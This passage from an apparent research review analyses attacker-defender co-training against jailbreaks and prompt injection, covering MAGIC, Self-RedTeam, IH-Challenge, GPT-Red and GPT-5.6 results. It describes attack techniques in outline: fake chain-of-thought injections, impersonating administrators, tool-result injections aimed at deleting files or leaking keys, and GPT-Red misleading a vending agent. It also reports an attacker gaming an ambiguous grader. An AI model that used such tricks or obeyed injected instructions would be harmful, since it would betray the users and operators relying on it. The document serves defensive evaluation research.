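Liu and colleagues also ran three adaptive attacks on the Qwen models. PAIR, in which a language model revises its prompt after each response, succeeded about half as often against the self-play versions of the 3B and 14B models as against the originals. X-Teaming, which spreads a request over several turns, still succeeded on 62% to 80% of the tested behaviours. They did not run these attacks on the fixed baseline, so the results show that self-play helps against adaptive attacks, but not whether it helps more than fixed training.

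### An attacker with a frozen opponent

Putting the harmful request inside a detailed story became the dominant tactic in the attacker-only variant. Its rewrites also became less faithful to the original requests. Self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse by a measure based on meaning.

Most of that gap seems to come from self-play avoiding a loss of variety. In a separate comparison, self-play attacks were only 4.1% more diverse than those from the untrained model. Three tactics still made up 82% of self-play attacks. The effective number of tactics, which accounts for how evenly attacks were spread across them, was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the attacker-only variant.

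Liu and colleagues also argue that the attacks are new because the original model assigns their wording a much lower probability than it assigns the wording of a comparison set. They write in the text that the comparison attacks came from the attacker-only variant, but in the table they attribute them to the untrained model. If the table is right, the result is weak evidence of novelty, since a model usually assigns a high probability to text it generated itself.

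### Separate attacker and defender

*MAGIC* argues that a shared model receives conflicting updates, so it gives the attacker and defender separate weights. The attacker first learns from 8,800 harmful rewrites in 20 styles, with reasoning added by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from harmless requests that another model made to look like attacks. The attacker and defender then take turns training on plain requests from WildJailbreak, switching every 15 steps.

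A judge model, Qwen3Guard, supplies the rewards. The defender gets +1 for a safe response and −1 for a harmful one. It gets another 0.5 if it was right to refuse or answer, and loses 0.5 if it was wrong. A defender that refuses everything gets 1.5 on harmful requests and 0.5 on harmless ones. The two kinds of request are equally common, so it averages 1.0 out of a possible 1.5. The defender can therefore do fairly well without learning to tell them apart.

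The paper compares the full method with three variants. The first has no attacker and trains the defender on plain requests. The second freezes the attacker after its initial training. The attacker still writes new prompts, but the defender's behavior doesn't affect them, so this is close to training on a very large fixed corpus. The third trains the attacker and defender together but skips the attacker's initial training.

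The table gives results on three static tests: WildJailbreak's attacks, its harmless prompts that resemble those attacks, and XSTest, a set of 250 hand-written harmless questions that sound unsafe.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak ASR | Lookalikes refused | XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 70.1% | 0.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain requests | 2.4% | 50.4% | 0.4% |
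| Qwen2.5-7B | Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 8.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Co-training, attacker not prepared | 8.0% | 12.4% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full method | 19.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 65.9% | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain requests | 7.3% | 48.8% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Frozen attacker | 2.8% | 32.0% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Co-training, attacker not prepared | 4.1% | 16.0% | 12.4% |
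| Llama 3.1 8B | Full method | 28.1% | 4.4% | 3.6% |

Two of these figures differ elsewhere in the paper. One table gives an ASR of 12.7% for Qwen trained on plain requests, and another gives 14.7% for Llama trained with the full method. With either set of figures, the full method has the highest ASR of the four trained versions on both models.

Its advantage is that it refuses fewer harmless requests. Compared with the frozen attacker on Qwen, it raises ASR by 7 points but lowers refusals by 5 points on the lookalikes and 13 on XSTest. On Llama, it raises ASR by 25 points but lowers refusals by 28 points on the lookalikes and 22 on XSTest.

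One explanation may be that the attacker, like the one in Self-RedTeam, receives a reward when the defender refuses a harmless request. As it learns, it can find harmless requests that the defender mistakes for attacks, and the defender then trains on those mistakes. A frozen attacker also writes harmless requests that resemble attacks, but it cannot adapt them to the current defender's errors.

The number of defender updates could also explain the results. *MAGIC* lists 200 training steps, split equally between attacker and defender, but does not report how many updates the defender received in each variant. If the 200 steps include the attacker's, the defender in the full method received about half as many updates as one trained alone. Less training would leave it closer to the original model, with a higher ASR and fewer refusals, and the WildJailbreak results fit that pattern. The XSTest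 results fit less well, because the full method refuses slightly fewer of those questions than the original models do.

### Why the fixed baselines disagree

Liu and colleagues and *MAGIC* both trained Qwen2.5-7B by RL on plain WildJailbreak requests, half harmful and half harmless, but got nearly opposite results. Liu and colleagues' defender let through 59.4% of WildJailbreak attacks and refused 1.5% of harmless lookalikes. The *MAGIC* defender let through between 2.4% and 12.7% of attacks and refused 50.4% of lookalikes.

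The data were of the same kind, so other choices must account for most of the difference. *MAGIC* used a stricter judge that counted controversial answers as harmful, a higher learning rate, and no penalty for drifting from the original model. Any of these could make a defender refuse more.

The apparent benefit of co-training therefore depends on how cautious the baseline is. Co-training lowers ASR and raises refusals compared with a permissive baseline, but raises ASR and lowers refusals compared with an overcautious one. To show that co-training gives a better balance between the two, researchers would have to train each method at several levels of caution and compare ASR at equal refusal rates, which neither paper does.

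Adding the ASR to the share of lookalikes refused gives a rough overall score that weights both errors equally. For Qwen2.5-7B without the ordinary demonstrations, the sum in Self-RedTeam falls from 61 points with plain requests to 38 with self-play. In *MAGIC*, it falls from at least 53 with plain requests to 21 with the frozen attacker and 23 with the full method. By this measure, adding rewritten prompts makes a large difference, but letting the attacker keep learning makes almost none. If XSTest refusals are used instead, the full method's sum is about 6 points lower than the frozen attacker's.

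### Stronger attackers and another judge

*MAGIC* tests the full method, the original model, Self-RedTeam and two defences that need no training against adaptive attacks, but not the plain-request or frozen-attacker variants. On Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that builds a library of strategies, succeeded in 75.0% of cases against the original model, 66.9% against Self-RedTeam and 54.7% against the full method. HarmBench's stored attacks succeeded against the same full-method model in 5.5% of cases.

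Part of that difference comes from the judge, which was GPT-4o in the adaptive tests instead of Qwen3Guard. The adaptive tests also included a control in which the attacker left HarmBench's plain harmful requests unchanged. The table compares the two judges' results on those requests.

| Qwen2.5-7B version | ASR, judged by Qwen3Guard | ASR, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 25.6% |
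| Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| *MAGIC* | 1.9% | 13.4% |

The judges score the original model similarly but differ on the trained ones. The fall of 23 points under one judge is a fall of 12 under the other. *MAGIC* used Qwen3Guard as the judge during training, so its defender may have learned to write answers that Qwen3Guard passes and GPT-4o does not. That can't fully explain the gap, because Self-RedTeam trained with WildGuard and shows a similar one. The comparisons with fixed data used Qwen3Guard or WildGuard, and GPT-4o might have ranked the variants differently.

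The choice of judge also makes it harder to tell whether separate weights work better than shared ones, as the paper claims. *MAGIC* has lower attack success rates than Self-RedTeam on most tests, but the two systems also differ in their training judge, RL algorithm and attacker preparation.

In a further experiment, the trained attacker rewrote 600 plain harmful requests once each, and GPT-4o judged the results. Replacing an untrained attacker with the trained one raised the ASR from 37.3% to 58.0% on the original Qwen2.5-7B, from 46.8% to 64.2% on Mistral 7B and from 24.7% to 31.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Against the defender from its own training run, the trained attacker succeeded in 9.0% of cases, compared with 10.5% for the untrained attacker.

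The attacker had thus learned techniques that work on unfamiliar models, but it was no better than an untrained attacker at finding its own opponent's remaining weaknesses. Similarly, in CoER's results on agents, its own attacker almost always failed, while GPT-5.4 still found weaknesses.

### Groups of agents

*AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) co-trained attackers with defenders that work in groups of three. After initial training on about 4,000 examples, the attackers rewrite harmful requests, and the defenders must stay safe while solving problems. The defenders' reward gives safety twice the weight of task success in the first half of training and reverses the weights in the second half.

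Some of the tested attacks are closer to prompt injection than ordinary jailbreaks are. One inserts adversarial prompts into messages between agents, another gives one agent a malicious profile, and a third alters the user's instructions. The attack success rate stayed below 20% for the co-trained systems and reached 38.33% for the baselines. Accuracy on reasoning tasks rose by up to 3.67%.

Those baselines were the untrained model, agents that check their own inputs, and a separate agent that inspects messages. None of them trained on stored attacks, so the gains support safety training in general but don't show whether the attacker needed to adapt.

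### What carries over to prompt injection

Attacks trained against a frozen opponent should also narrow in prompt injection, because the narrowing comes from rewarding success, whatever the attack's subject. He et al. suspected the same problem in the stored injections from PISmith. Co-training reduced the narrowing in Self-RedTeam, but the DAN results suggest that a defender can still miss a style its attacker seldom uses.

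Harmless lookalikes could also help agents. The attackers in ARLAS and CoER write only injections, so they never search for legitimate text that the defender wrongly ignores. For example, an attacker could earn reward by writing a file of setup instructions that the agent refuses to follow, even though the user asked it to. This differs from rewarding an injection for making the agent break down, because the instructions would be legitimate.

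The low ASRs do not carry over to prompt injection, because a chat defender can reach them while refusing half of all suspicious-looking requests. Both chat systems also train the defender to recognise harmful content, which would not help against a harmless injected instruction such as the yoga question in Meta-SecAlign's training data.

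## Online attackers in OpenAI's model training

In March 2026, Guo and colleagues at OpenAI released IH-Challenge, a dataset of conflicts between instructions. Most of the conflicts concern harmless rules, such as whether a reply must contain the word "kiwi", so a model has to work out who gave an instruction to know whether to follow it. Guo and colleagues used the dataset and a frozen attacker to train GPT-5-Mini. Four months later, *GPT-Red*, by Wallace and colleagues, described a larger system that also trains the attacker.

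OpenAI was using automated attackers before either paper appeared. In December 2025, it gave its browser agent a new adversarially trained model after its automated attackers found a new class of prompt injection. The two papers explain the training in much more detail than OpenAI's announcement of the update did.

### Fixed tasks with live attacks

Each IH-Challenge task is a conversation with an instruction from a high-ranking role, such as the system message, and a placeholder for a message from a lower-ranking role. The attacker writes that message during training. Each task also includes a short Python program that grades the defender's reply. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN, for example, the program can search the reply for the digits.

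A language model wrote the tasks and graders, along with sample replies that should pass or fail. Guo and colleagues ran each grader on its samples, dropped any task whose grader misjudged them, and finished with a manual review. A grader also has to stay correct whatever the attacker writes, and it can because it checks only whether the reply follows the high-ranking instruction, which the attacker can't change.

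Programs avoid some of the mistakes that judge models make. In one of the paper's examples, the system message asked for a sentiment label in lower case, and a lower-ranking message asked for a capital letter. The defender correctly answered "positive", but a judge model scored the attacker as the winner. Training on that verdict would have penalised the defender for following the hierarchy. But short programs can grade only simple tasks. Guo and colleagues left out jailbreaks, for instance, because a program can't determine whether a reply is harmful.

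The tasks must also stay easy under attack. If the system message asked for a word count, an attacker could win by pasting in thousands of words, and the defender would practise counting instead of following the hierarchy. The tasks fall into four groups. Those in the first have a single rule, and those in the second combine two to six. The third group requires the model to find something in a message and report it in a strict format. The fourth consists of harmless requests that look forbidden, to discourage over-refusal.

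The attacker is a frozen model without safety guardrails. It writes a candidate message and sends it to a testing tool. The tool inserts the message into the conversation, gets a reply from the current defender and returns the grader's verdict, sometimes with the reply. The attacker revises and retests the message until it settles on a version or reaches its limit on calls. The defender then answers the final message several times, the program grades each answer, and RL makes the passing answers more likely.

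### GPT-5-Mini before and after

The table gives robustness, the share of prompts for which the reply obeys the higher-ranking instruction.

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Conversations, system against user | 84% | 95% |
| Conversations, developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| Conversations, system against developer | 86% | 86% |
| TensorTrust, developer against user | 76% | 91% |
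| OpenAI's internal injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |

The conversations in the second to fourth rows come from people attacking earlier OpenAI models. TensorTrust's attacks come from an online game in which players try to get past a model guarding a password. Training helped in most of these tests but made no difference when the system and developer instructions conflicted.

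The sixteen-test average somewhat overstates how well the training transfers. Guo and colleagues list scores for twelve tests from outside the IH-Challenge task set, and the average for these rises from 88.9% to 94.8%. If these twelve are among the sixteen, the other four must have risen from about 70% to 92% on average, and those would be the tests on IH-Challenge's own kinds of task.

The largest gain is on the internal injection test, which hides attacks in tool results. Many of these attacks are meant to make an agent send malicious emails. IH-Challenge puts its attacks in user and developer messages, so the model seems to have applied what it learned to tool results, a role that the training attacks never used. But the test is static, and the gain on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, is only three points. Guo and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack through tool results.

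The training also made the model more responsive to safety rules. When the system message contained a safety policy, the share of unsafe replies to difficult requests fell from 6.6% before training to 0.7% after. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes the trained version as an internal model, so these figures don't describe a released product.

### People and a trained attacker against the finished model

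For a harder test, Guo and colleagues hired 127 remote workers in the United States, with qualifications from high school diplomas to PhDs, to attack the model and revise their attempts. Each worker received ten different assignments, each pairing one of 19 types of IH-Challenge task with one of three systems: the original GPT-5-Mini, the trained version, or the trained version with an output monitor. The monitor is a second copy of the trained model that checks each reply for violations.

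In addition to base pay, workers who broke a combination shared a prize pot. The pot contained $30 for each worker assigned to that combination, and most pots held $510. Each successful worker earned more when fewer others succeeded, which rewarded effort on hard tasks and discouraged workers from sharing successful attacks.

| System | Tasks | Tasks broken | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt |
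|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 36.2% | 32.8 | 1.5% |
| After training | 265 | 11.7% | 52.4 | 0.4% |
| After training, with monitor | 268 | 7.1% | 43.1 | 0.2% |

The fall from 36.2% to 11.7%, or from 98 broken tasks to 31, is much too large to be chance. Guo and colleagues take the higher number of attempts as a sign of greater effort, though it would also rise if people stopped once they had succeeded. The monitor's additional benefit is less certain, because the 95% interval for the 4.6-point difference runs from about −0.3 to 9.5 points if the tasks are independent.

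These workers were new opponents, but they attacked the same types of task the model had trained on. The result shows that the defence holds up against people who adapt, which a static test cannot show. It does not show that the defence extends to unfamiliar tasks.

Guo and colleagues then froze the trained model and used RL to train a new attacker against it, starting from a version of GPT-5 with its safety guardrails removed. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose steadily on all three groups of tasks that involve a conflict, so training against a frozen attacker had left weaknesses that a learning attacker could find. The success rate was lower on all three with the monitor in place, even though static tests had suggested that adding such safeguards to this model would reduce its capability more than it improved its robustness.

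CoER's attacker made almost no progress in the equivalent test, but it had few early successes to learn from. The GPT-5 attacker, by contrast, came from a stronger model than its target, so the comparison doesn't show that CoER's defender was more secure. Guo and colleagues also didn't train the same attacker against the original GPT-5-Mini, so their experiment can't show how much harder the defender's training made it to attack the model.

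IH-Challenge doesn't include a run that trains on fixed attacks while keeping everything else the same. The two versions of GPT-5-Mini differ in all of the additional training, including the tasks, the graders and the RL itself, so any of these could account for the gains. Guo and colleagues criticise an earlier RL method that used similar tasks with fixed attack strings, calling its attacks less adversarial, but they didn't train GPT-5-Mini with that method.

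Guo and colleagues could fairly easily have added the missing training run on fixed attacks. To build a static test set, they had their attacker write messages against a single saved defender and stored the results. They could have built a training set the same way and trained a second copy of GPT-5-Mini on it, with the same tasks, graders and attacker but no fresh attacks. OpenAI has released the tasks and graders, so another laboratory could run this comparison on an open model.

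### GPT-Red's training loop

Guo and colleagues ended by asking what would happen if an attacker and a defender trained together. GPT-Red is an attacker trained this way, but with a population of defenders instead of one. Wallace and colleagues call the method self-play, although the attacker and defenders are separate models. The attacker started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and its opponents included GPT-5.5 and earlier production models.

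One iteration has seven steps:

1. The software picks a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender from the population.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually a tool result, and what the attack must achieve, such as deleting files or sending a secret key to an outside address. It also gives the attacker some information about the task, typically the user's last message.
3. The attacker tries out attacks on the defender and submits one. The software discards the trial runs.
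4. Programs and language models check that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The software inserts the attack and resumes the defender's run from that point.
6. Graders check whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task.
7. RL updates the attacker and the defender.

The software discards the trial runs, so the defender trains only on the attack that the attacker selects to submit. Resuming the run at the point of attack should also avoid wasting runs, as happened in CoER when runs ended before the defender reached an injection.

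Wallace and colleagues made most of the tasks from ordinary training tasks for agents by letting the attacker edit one part of what the defender reads. These tasks cover web browsing, connected services such as email and calendars, function calls and coding. Some attacks are images, such as an altered receipt or an advertisement on a page. For direct injections, the researchers expanded the IH-Challenge tasks. Because ordinary training tasks can be converted, the defender's tasks can become as varied as OpenAI's general training data, whereas ARLAS and CoER each use a limited set of environments.

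### The query tool

In step 3, the attacker has a terminal and a tool for testing attacks. It saves an attack in a file and passes the file's location to the tool, which inserts the attack and runs the defender. The tool can return the defender's whole run, comments from judge models and the probability of each token the defender wrote. The attacker can use these probabilities to improve an attack that fails, because a change in wording may make the wanted action ten times as probable without yet making it happen. The defender therefore trains against an attacker with more information than most real attackers would have.

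Because the attacker can write programs, it can also run many tests at once. In one example, it tried several wordings of the same trick five times each before choosing one. In another, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers.

Wallace and colleagues compared two ways of using a frozen attacker on IH-Challenge tasks. The attacker either wrote its attacks independently or wrote them one at a time, seeing each result before writing the next. Both methods used the same number of calls, and a task counted as broken if any attack succeeded. The sequential attacker broke more tasks, and its lead grew as the number of calls rose. Feedback also helped CoER's attacker.

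### Validity checks and grader loopholes

GPT-Red is allowed to change a single tool result or a small set of files, but not files with special authority, such as the file where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent. Some tasks also require the attack to follow the tool's usual format or stay within a length limit. If an attack replaces an image that the user's task depends on, the new image must preserve the facts needed for the answer.

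These rules limit where and how the attacker can write, but they don't stop it from exploiting the grader. In one of the direct tasks, the system message banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation, though few people would read the rule that way. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly used such ambiguous prompts, and one of their benchmarks consists of them. A defender that improves on this benchmark may be learning how the grader applies a rule more than how to resist manipulation.

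Guo and colleagues suggested that co-training at scale may need programmed graders, because otherwise attacker and defender could drift away from the real goal. The Chinese example shows that a program can be objective and still measure the wrong thing. An attacker that keeps learning will probably find such a gap sooner than a fixed dataset would expose it. That helps developers repair the grader, but it does harm if training continues without a repair.

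### A varied population of defenders

Wallace and colleagues tested whether a varied population of models keeps an attacker from settling on one kind of attack. They trained an attacker against nine frozen models, then tried the attacks it found against each one on the other eight. Many didn't transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses. A developer who stores attacks made for one model should therefore expect some of them to fail on the next model.

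Wallace and colleagues also looked for signs of forgetting by pairing saved attackers with saved defenders from a co-training run. Later attackers were better than earlier ones against almost every defender, old or new. This is evidence against the cycling in the toy game with styles A and B, where a later attacker may be no better than an earlier one. The attackers' success rate dipped each time the defender learned to stop a strategy, then recovered when they found another. The attackers made crude attempts to override the system message early in training and only later used what Wallace and colleagues call fake chain-of-thought attacks, which imitate the defender's private reasoning.

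When OpenAI trained only the attacker, the attacker did well against the defender it was training on but worse against other defenders, and it was more likely to repeat one strategy. OpenAI reports this result without figures, but it agrees with what Liu and colleagues found for jailbreaks.

### Defenders trained against three attackers

One experiment in *GPT-Red* does hold the tasks constant while changing the attacker. It uses IH-Challenge tasks and a smaller model from the GPT-5 series as the defender. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three attackers:

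- a frozen model that writes attacks from a prompt and cannot query the defender;
- a frozen model that can query the defender and revise its attacks;
- an attacker whose weights change along with the defender's.

During training, they measured each defender's average robustness to held-out direct injections. The defender facing the co-trained attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

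Of the three attackers, the one without queries comes close to a fixed corpus, like the frozen attacker in *MAGIC*, because nothing the defender learns affects what it writes. The other two respond to the defender. Comparing the two frozen attackers isolates the effect of feedback, and comparing the frozen attacker that gets feedback with the one that learns shows the added effect of learning. ARLAS, by contrast, found that a co-trained attacker had no advantage over a frozen one that revised its injections, unless old attackers stayed in training.

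The choice of benchmarks may have helped the co-trained defender. Wallace and colleagues describe six benchmarks of direct injection. Four contain attacks collected from trained attackers, and a fifth mixes attacks from co-training, frozen attackers and repeated sampling. Only TensorTrust's attacks came entirely from people. If the average covers these six, most of the test attacks came from the kind of opponent the co-trained defender had faced in training. The attacks were new to all three defenders, but their style may have been more familiar to the co-trained one. A separate result for TensorTrust would show whether that defender's lead held against attacks written by people.

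The experiment also has no defender trained on stored attacks from an already trained attacker. Such a run would show whether the advantage comes from the attacker's strength or from its continued adaptation while the defender trains. In CoER, attacks of this kind made the demonstrations much more effective. The paper also doesn't state whether the three runs used equal compute, and updating the attacker's weights takes extra compute.

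### How OpenAI trained GPT-5.6

Wallace and colleagues set out to protect GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026. GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders that trained alongside GPT-Red. OpenAI states in its announcement of GPT-Red that it used GPT-Red to generate injections for GPT-5.6 after GPT-Red had finished training. The attacker's weights therefore did not change in response to GPT-5.6.

At least some of the attacks formed a fixed dataset. Wallace and colleagues measured how often each of a set of GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. The attacks had to exist already to be split this way. GPT-Red may also have written other attacks during GPT-5.6's training while querying the current version of the model. That would have made it a frozen online attacker, as in IH-Challenge, but the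 paper doesn't specify whether this happened.

Co-training produced the attacker, which then generated training data for GPT-5.6, much as RETA trains an attacker first and stores its successful injections. GPT-5.6 is therefore not an example of a production model hardened by direct co-training. If it is robust, that supports using a strong, co-trained attacker as a source of attacks, but provides little evidence about whether the deployed model itself has to train against an attacker that keeps learning.

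The experiment has no matched control either. OpenAI did not release a second GPT-5.6 trained on attacks written by people or by an untrained model. Wallace and colleagues compare GPT-5.6 with earlier models, which differ in general abilities and the rest of their training.

### GPT-5.6 under attack

The table converts OpenAI's results to attack success rates. The figures for GPT-Red's live attacks are for Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

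| Attacks | Attacker sees GPT-5.6's responses | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, direct | Yes | 0.05% |
| Stored fake chain-of-thought attacks, direct | No | 4.1% |
| GPT-Red, indirect | Yes | 3.77% |
| Stored GPT-Red attacks from the held-out sets, indirect | No | 11% to just under 50% |
| Stored attacks by people, indirect | No | 0% |

The improvement over earlier models is large. Fake chain-of-thought attacks succeeded 94.8% of the time against GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had trained to follow the instruction hierarchy, but not against strong automated attackers. On its hardest direct benchmark, OpenAI reports one-sixth as many failures for Sol as for its best production model from four months earlier.

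The 0.05% is less impressive than it seems because GPT-Red wrote both the training attacks and the test attacks. CoER's defender was also nearly perfect against its own attacker but did much worse against GPT-5.4. The stored fake chain-of-thought attacks, which came from an attacker that specialised in them, succeeded about eighty times as often as GPT-Red's live direct attacks, even though they couldn't adapt to GPT-5.6. Some of that gap is due to selection, since a benchmark of collected attacks contains fewer weak attempts. Even so, attackers can succeed more often than GPT-Red did. Wallace and colleagues report no test with a new attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6, although such a test revealed remaining weaknesses in GPT-5-Mini.

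The range in the fourth row comes from deliberately difficult tests, which include the stronger half of the sorted attacks, one dataset held out from each area such as web search, and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 had not trained on any of these, but it resisted more than half of the attacks in each set and 89% in the best case. Errors in the labels and graders account for some of the failures. The result suggests that training on weaker stored attacks gives some protection against stronger ones, as Meta-SecAlign's training did on a much smaller scale.

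For the live indirect test, OpenAI recreated the scenarios of a public competition held in 2025. GPT-Red could query each model and revise its attacks. The 3.77% success rate is an average over single attempts, but a determined attacker would make many. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed in about 54% of cases. Successes probably cluster in a few vulnerable scenarios, so the real share of scenarios broken would be lower, though still well above 3.77%. However, OpenAI ran the test without the additional safeguards that surround its products.

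People wrote the attacks in the last row of the table during the same competition. The grader recorded one success, but Wallace and colleagues inspected it and found that it was a grading mistake. This is a static test, because the attackers were targeting other models and couldn't revise their attacks against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 would presumably do worse if they could.

### Scores in the system cards

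OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety tests, with each major model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores for GPT-5.6 and earlier models on two sets of known injection attacks. Higher scores are better. Terra and Luna are the cheaper versions of GPT-5.6.

| Attacks | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected services | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
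| Search and function calling | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | – | 91.0% | 94.6% | 89.7% |

The test on connected services can no longer distinguish recent models. GPT-5.5 had a perfect score before OpenAI trained any model on attacks from the finished GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026), a later card covering the versions that went into ChatGPT in August, reports 100% for Sol at its lowest reasoning setting. The older GPT-5.3 Instant scores 99.8% on the same test.

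It is also unclear how much of the earlier progress came from trained attackers. The largest gain on connected services, 32 points, came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. According to the GPT-Red paper, OpenAI was using attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors as early as GPT-5.2, but the public announcement says this began with GPT-5.3. If the announcement is right, OpenAI achieved that gain by other means. The search and function-calling scores rise more gradually and still leave room for improvement, so they are better for comparing GPT-5.6 with its predecessors. However, they don't separate GPT-Red's contribution from everything else that changed between models.

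OpenAI added results from GPT-Red to the card on 3 August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna, the cheapest model, was the hardest of the three to attack in this test but the easiest in the stored test of search and function calling. The differences are small, but they don't suggest that a more capable model is automatically more robust.

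Indirect attacks succeeded against Sol about 75 times as often as direct ones. One reason may be that the direct tests closely resemble tasks GPT-5.6 trained on, while the indirect scenarios came from an outside competition. An agent also can't simply ignore a tool result that contains an attack, because it may need the rest of the result for the user's task.

### Evidence from outside OpenAI

Every robustness figure for GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.6 in these papers and cards comes from OpenAI's own tests. The most independent tests use attacks written by outsiders (the competition attacks and TensorTrust), but OpenAI ran and graded those too. TechRepublic concludes that independent testing is still needed to find out how well the results transfer to other applications.

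In a September update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-5.6's successor, OpenAI wrote of its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same reasoning applies to injection tests, where a model with a near-perfect score against one attacker can score much lower against another.

GPT-Red has been tested once on a system built by another company, an Andon Labs agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Wallace and colleagues gave it a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It did this partly by posing as a trusted administrator. The attack shows that what GPT-Red learned in training works on an unfamiliar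 agent. Nobody has reported the corresponding test of the defender, GPT-5.6, in which an outside team trains its own attacker against it.

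## Which failures each source of attacks uncovers

Three claims about learned attackers often appear together but need different evidence. One is that a learned attacker succeeds more often than people or stored attacks do. Researchers can test this by running each source of attacks against the same defender on the same tasks and comparing success rates. A higher rate doesn't show that the attacker found a new kind of attack, because it may have just worded a familiar trick better.

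A stronger claim is that learned attackers find kinds of attack that fixed corpora lack. To establish this, researchers have to sort the attacks by how they mislead the model and check which of those methods the corpora already contained, because success rates don't show what kinds of attack succeeded.

Developers also hope that training a model on the attacks a learned attacker finds will protect it against other attackers. To test this, researchers need to compare models that differ only in the attacks they were trained on, using an attacker unrelated to any of those attacks.

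### GPT-Red and human attackers

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from the 2025 competition that OpenAI also used to test GPT-5.6. In each scenario, they replaced the human-written attack with one written by a model, using GPT-5.1 as the defender. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without access to the defender, its average ASR was about the same as the people's. It did much better when it could test attacks on the defender and revise them. GPT-Red, which could also do this, had the highest average ASR, well above the people's.

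GPT-Red's training started from GPT-5.5's weights, so the difference in their success rates when both could query the defender roughly shows the effect of that training. GPT-Red tended to run more tests, but it also succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 when both ran the same number. The comparison with people is harder to interpret because people and models may have had different feedback and numbers of attempts.

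On these scenarios, the attacks GPT-5.5 wrote without access worked about as well as attacks written by people. A developer can ask a model for attacks of this kind and store them in a fixed dataset.

In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. Both could move between scenarios and reuse what they had learned. Over three runs each, they made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress while GPT-Red broke harder ones. Attack training had helped GPT-Red find failures that a capable model without it missed using the same tools, though ten scenarios is a small sample.

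### New wording or a new kind of attack

The fake chain-of-thought attack is the best-documented candidate for a new kind of attack found by GPT-Red. OpenAI's earlier training had given GPT-5.1 almost no protection against it. Wallace and colleagues write that the attack was new when GPT-Red found it, but that another research group discovered it at around the same time. A learned attacker can therefore find a kind of attack that a developer's training data lacks, but people may find it too.

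One example doesn't show how often this happens. The measure of diversity that Wang and colleagues used for ARLAS covers the attacker's whole output. If $e_j$ is the embedding of injection $j$, the list of numbers that represents its meaning, the average distance between the $n$ injections pooled so far is

$$\text{APD} = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{j} \sum_{k} \big(1 - \cos(e_j, e_k)\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, which gives a distance of 0. During RL, the average rose for both the Gemma and the Qwen attackers.

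Part of this rise may come from the formula. As printed, it also pairs each injection with itself, at a distance of 0, and these pairs make up a smaller share of the total as the pool grows. If each stage adds ten injections and any two different injections are 0.9 apart, the average is 0.81 after one stage and about 0.88 after four, although the attacks have not become more varied. The size of this effect depends on how many injections each stage adds.

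Even a correct measure of the distance between attacks would not show how many strategies they use. Suppose two injections both pose as an administrator, but one discusses a flight and the other an invoice. They are far apart in topic but use the same trick. A third injection that discusses the same invoice but poses as the agent's own notes could be close in meaning to the second, even though it misleads the agent in a different way. He and colleagues make this objection to embedding distance and propose comparing descriptions of the attacks' strategies instead.

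### A strong attacker with two templates

He and colleagues became concerned about strategy after a pilot experiment with RL-Hammer, an attacker that Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025. RL-Hammer trains with GRPO against both an undefended model and a defended one, so that it finds some successful attacks early.

In the pilot, He and colleagues used RL-Hammer to generate attacks on Qwen3-4B and added them to a training set of fixed templates. They converted the runs where an attack succeeded into demonstrations of safe behaviour and fine-tuned a defender on them. Although RL-Hammer could write anything, its attacks concentrated on two templates already in AgentDojo, so it mostly contributed variations on known attacks.

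The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 25.7% to 30.7% against one family of templates absent from the training set, and He and colleagues conclude that the training failed to generalise. But the average ASR over five such families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the ASR of an evolutionary search fell from 57.5% to 40.0%.

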